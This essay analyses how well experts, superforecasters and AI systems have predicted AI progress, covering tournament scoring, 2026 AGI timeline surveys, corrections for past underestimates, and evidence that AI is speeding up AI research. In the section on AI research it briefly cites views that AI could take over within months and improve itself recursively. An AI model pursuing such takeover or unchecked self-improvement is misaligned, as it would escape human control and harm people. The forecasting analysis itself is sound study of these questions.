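Experts' underestimates of AI progress in mathematics are a good reason to expect AI's next achievements earlier than most experts say. How much earlier depends on whether forecasters make the same mistake about other kinds of work. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a little evidence on this, because its organisers scored the same people's forecasts on several subjects and also knew what they believed about the distant future.

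### Whose forecasts to prefer

On the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could settle by mid-2025, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

The tournament gives no general reason to prefer superforecasters to domain experts, or the reverse. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI questions and made up the difference on the climate questions, but accuracy on a question about hydrogen doesn't help predict when AI will reach a milestone. The AI specialists therefore deserve more weight on AI timelines, although the evidence is only four related questions.

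*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Steinhardt's contests, that forecasters' accuracy on short-range AI questions should guide how much weight their long-range forecasts get. However, it describes Hypermind's paid entrants as superforecasters, and Steinhardt thought they weren't very good at AI questions. The tournament is better evidence about superforecasters.

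The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. A median helps because people's errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares. Suppose 80 forecasters share a tendency to be five years late, and their individual dates scatter around that with a standard deviation of ten years. Their median will still be about five years late, give or take a year and a half. This is roughly what happened with the Olympiad, where both groups' medians were years too late. A group's median is therefore a better guide than one eminent person's date, but close agreement within the group doesn't show that the date is right.

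There is weak evidence that the median forecast did slightly better than the "no change" formula, which individual forecasters had failed to beat. It did not beat the formula that extends the current trend, so an expert whose date departs from the trend should be able to explain why. But the formulas are a poor replacement for experts on AI, since a trend line through the MATH scores of early 2022 would have completely failed to predict Minerva's score.

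The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. A person's record on the 38 questions is therefore no reason to believe or dismiss their view of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Such views aren't necessarily equally reasonable, since the questions may have been too few, and too much about slow-moving quantities, to separate people who understand AI from people who don't.

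The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, that result alone will favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by nine to one.

### What the expert panel expected in 2026

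In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

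According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between the published points. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it shows that the typical expert was more sceptical than the headline date suggests.

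The institute's article measures the change in AI's expected impact by 2040, not in the expected year of AGI, although its title mentions updated timelines. Panellists had rated that impact in mid-2025 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

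| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as the experts did and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups, which fits the superforecasters' worse record on AI. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that.

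The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record for 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had raised its expectations of AI but still underestimated its progress in software. For eight-hour tasks, superforecasters named 2028 and experts 2030, although experts usually give the earlier date.

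These answers came months before the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof, so they don't reflect either result. The panel's next two waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers longer lives and greater wealth.

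### Correcting a date for past errors

A hypothetical forecaster says in 2026 that AI will match professionals at nearly all desk work by 2050, 24 years later. How much would the record in mathematics move a date like that?

Dividing the expected wait is a more sensible correction than subtracting a fixed number of years. The superforecasters of 2022 expected to wait 13 years for the Olympiad gold and waited three, so their estimate was about four times too long, as was the 2016 survey's estimate for publishable theorems. A quarter of the 24 years until 2050 is six, so the corrected median is 2032. The superforecasters' date was still about nine years late after every allowance for the rules, and subtracting nine years from 2050 would give 2041, but the same subtraction would turn a five-year forecast into a date in the past.

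That calculation treats desk work like mathematics. Suppose instead that AI needs half of the 24 years to master checkable tasks and the other half to master work that needs a person's judgement. If forecasters overestimate only the time for checkable tasks, those twelve years shrink to three and the total falls to 15 years, for a median of 2041. The experiments with programmers and laboratory novices suggest that forecasters can also expect too much of AI in practical work, so the table includes a case in which the work that needs judgement takes 50% longer than forecast.

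| Assumption about the 24-year wait | Corrected wait | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is for checkable tasks | 6 years | 2032 |
| Half of it is | 15 years | 2041 |
| Half of it is, and the other half takes 50% longer | 21 years | 2047 |
| None of it is | 24 years | 2050 |

The same errors in mathematics therefore support any date from 2032 to 2050, depending on an assumption that evidence from mathematics cannot test. If AI learns both kinds of work at the same time instead of one after the other, the date depends on the slower one, and correcting for the errors might not change it.

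Some evidence suggests that AI is much better at easily checked work than at other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the easy-to-verify software tasks AI can handle are about 20 times longer than those it can handle on METR's tests and similar ones. The writer had expected a factor of about four. But the same post treats this as a reason to expect faster progress overall, because AI that is useful sooner also speeds up AI research. If that is right, success at checkable tasks shortens the wait for AI that can do the rest.

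A factor of four is probably too large as a general rule. We can calculate a milestone's factor only after AI reaches it, so the sample contains only early arrivals, such as the famous open problem in the 2023 survey. It leaves out milestones that had equally distant forecasts but that AI hasn't reached, and their factors will be smaller. By Alexander's count, about as many of the 2016 survey's milestones had come late as early by 2023.

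Forecasters may have already corrected for underestimating progress, in which case correcting their forecasts again would overshoot. Respondents to the FrontierMath survey after o3 guessed about ten points too high. But people can keep underestimating progress even when they know they tend to. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the time horizon at 50% reliability would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a figure she had already raised in case the recent faster trend continued. By early March, a new Claude model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

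AI researchers as a group may not have corrected their timelines at all. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054, compared with 2050 in the 2023 survey. The organisers may have calculated the two dates differently, but there is no sign that the expected date was getting closer, less than two years before AI solved one.

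A reader who can't choose between the assumptions can weight them, for example by giving a 30% chance to 2032 being the right median, 50% to 2041 and 20% to 2050. If the yearly chance of success is constant under each assumption, the combined median is about 2038, and the chance of success by 2032 is about 30%, compared with 16% for the uncorrected forecast. These weights are invented, and someone who doubts that the mathematical record applies to desk work will choose others. But even a modest weight on that record noticeably raises the chance of early success, while moving the median much less than dividing by four would.

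The correction also has to depend on who is forecasting. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described AI reaching superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as it described, which they later revised to about 75%. Dividing their timelines by four would make a small error much larger. Todd found that AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, and suggests that something they expect in six months will probably take six to eighteen months.

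### From theorems to AI research

Some people see the mathematical results as evidence about AI's ability to do AI research. If AI could take over that research, each generation would help build the next, and every other milestone might arrive sooner. Häggström thinks the best systems may be able to start this process within months. He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the skills AI research requires, and that software engineering and cybersecurity, which are also close to AI research, advanced enormously in the same year.

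In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that whatever method proved the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Nobody can make a weapon from uranium at that level, but the same process might enrich it further.

The usual reply is that AI's benchmark scores improve faster than its usefulness. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The best evidence comes from AI companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the tasks AI completes in OpenAI's and Google's own work with the task lengths that benchmark scores imply. For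 September 2026, the scores implied that the best system could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

Naam blames the benchmarks, which need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong and so favour well-defined problems over the messier problems of actual research. The same explanation fits the forecasting errors in other fields. It also weakens the inference from progress in proving theorems to progress in AI research, since much of that research isn't well defined either.

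However, Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an estimate, made by converting a general index of benchmark scores into task lengths, and critics questioned whether that index was the right one. They also suggested that Anthropic might be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam can't rule this out because Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam criticises. A low figure for reliable tasks also doesn't show that AI adds little, because a researcher who checks the output and discards the failures can gain a lot from a system that fails often.

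A more direct test is whether AI companies are progressing faster. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published at the end of November, according to The News International.

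The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs more and more help just to keep a steady pace, and AI could be providing that help. The steady index shows that no runaway acceleration had begun at Google DeepMind by October, but AI may still have contributed a lot.

Anthropic's case looks different. METR estimated in November that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before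 2029, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. The whole team now thinks such AI will probably come in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

The team estimated the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave results from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These dates support one another less than they seem to, because the methods draw heavily on METR's report and Anthropic's own data. If those sources overstate the speed-up, nearly all the dates are too early. Outsiders also cannot check METR's report properly, because Anthropic removed so much evidence from it. However, Lifland does not always expect fast progress, having thought in 2021 that the crowd was too optimistic about MATH.

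Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. The people he lists as having revised their views include Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano, who had given AI only an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 and now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

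The Riemann proof adds less to this dispute than either side's measurements do. It shows that training on checkable work can go much further than most people believed, but not whether AI research is checkable enough for the same thing to happen there. That depends on experiments, computing power and judgement. The most direct evidence on it is currently the steady index at Google DeepMind and the estimate for Anthropic, which support different conclusions.

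### Could AI systems forecast better?

If experts are late and their corrections are uncertain, one alternative is to ask AI systems for the dates. They have become good forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of ForecastBench's questions are about how a published series, such as a share price, will move, and others come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. On the questions from those sites, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median.

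The institute admits that the comparison has a weakness. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with today's systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts stay fixed. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that superforecasters had warned that the benchmark's design made an early win for AI likely, for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill.

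Another objection is that a system could look like an expert on questions from prediction sites by repeating the crowd's answer, which forecasters see as the current price. In November 2026, for example, the crowd's answer for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

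Live contests avoid the problem of the frozen opponent. Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier, and that the latest margin could easily be chance. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking. These contests are also better evidence than tests on questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions the reliability of such tests because information about the outcome can leak into the system.

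de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind on the subject. A year before, de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, partly because they didn't seem able to produce new insights. Their solutions to open mathematical problems removed that reason, and by August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems.

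However, Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, but a solution to Navier–Stokes came in September. Claude's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was even lower. AI forecasters' ability to match superforecasters is little help in predicting AI progress, where superforecasters did worse than the specialists.

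AI forecasters are also weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. Alexander reports that the systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. He adds that the specialists he spoke to still rated AI forecasters below the best superforecasters. Many AI timelines are conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and the panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

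One clear advantage of AI forecasters is that they can answer the same question again every day at little cost, so their forecasts can stay current, unlike old entries on Metaculus. That would have helped in the autumn of 2026, when AI was solving famous problems every few weeks and many Metaculus forecasters had not revised their dates.
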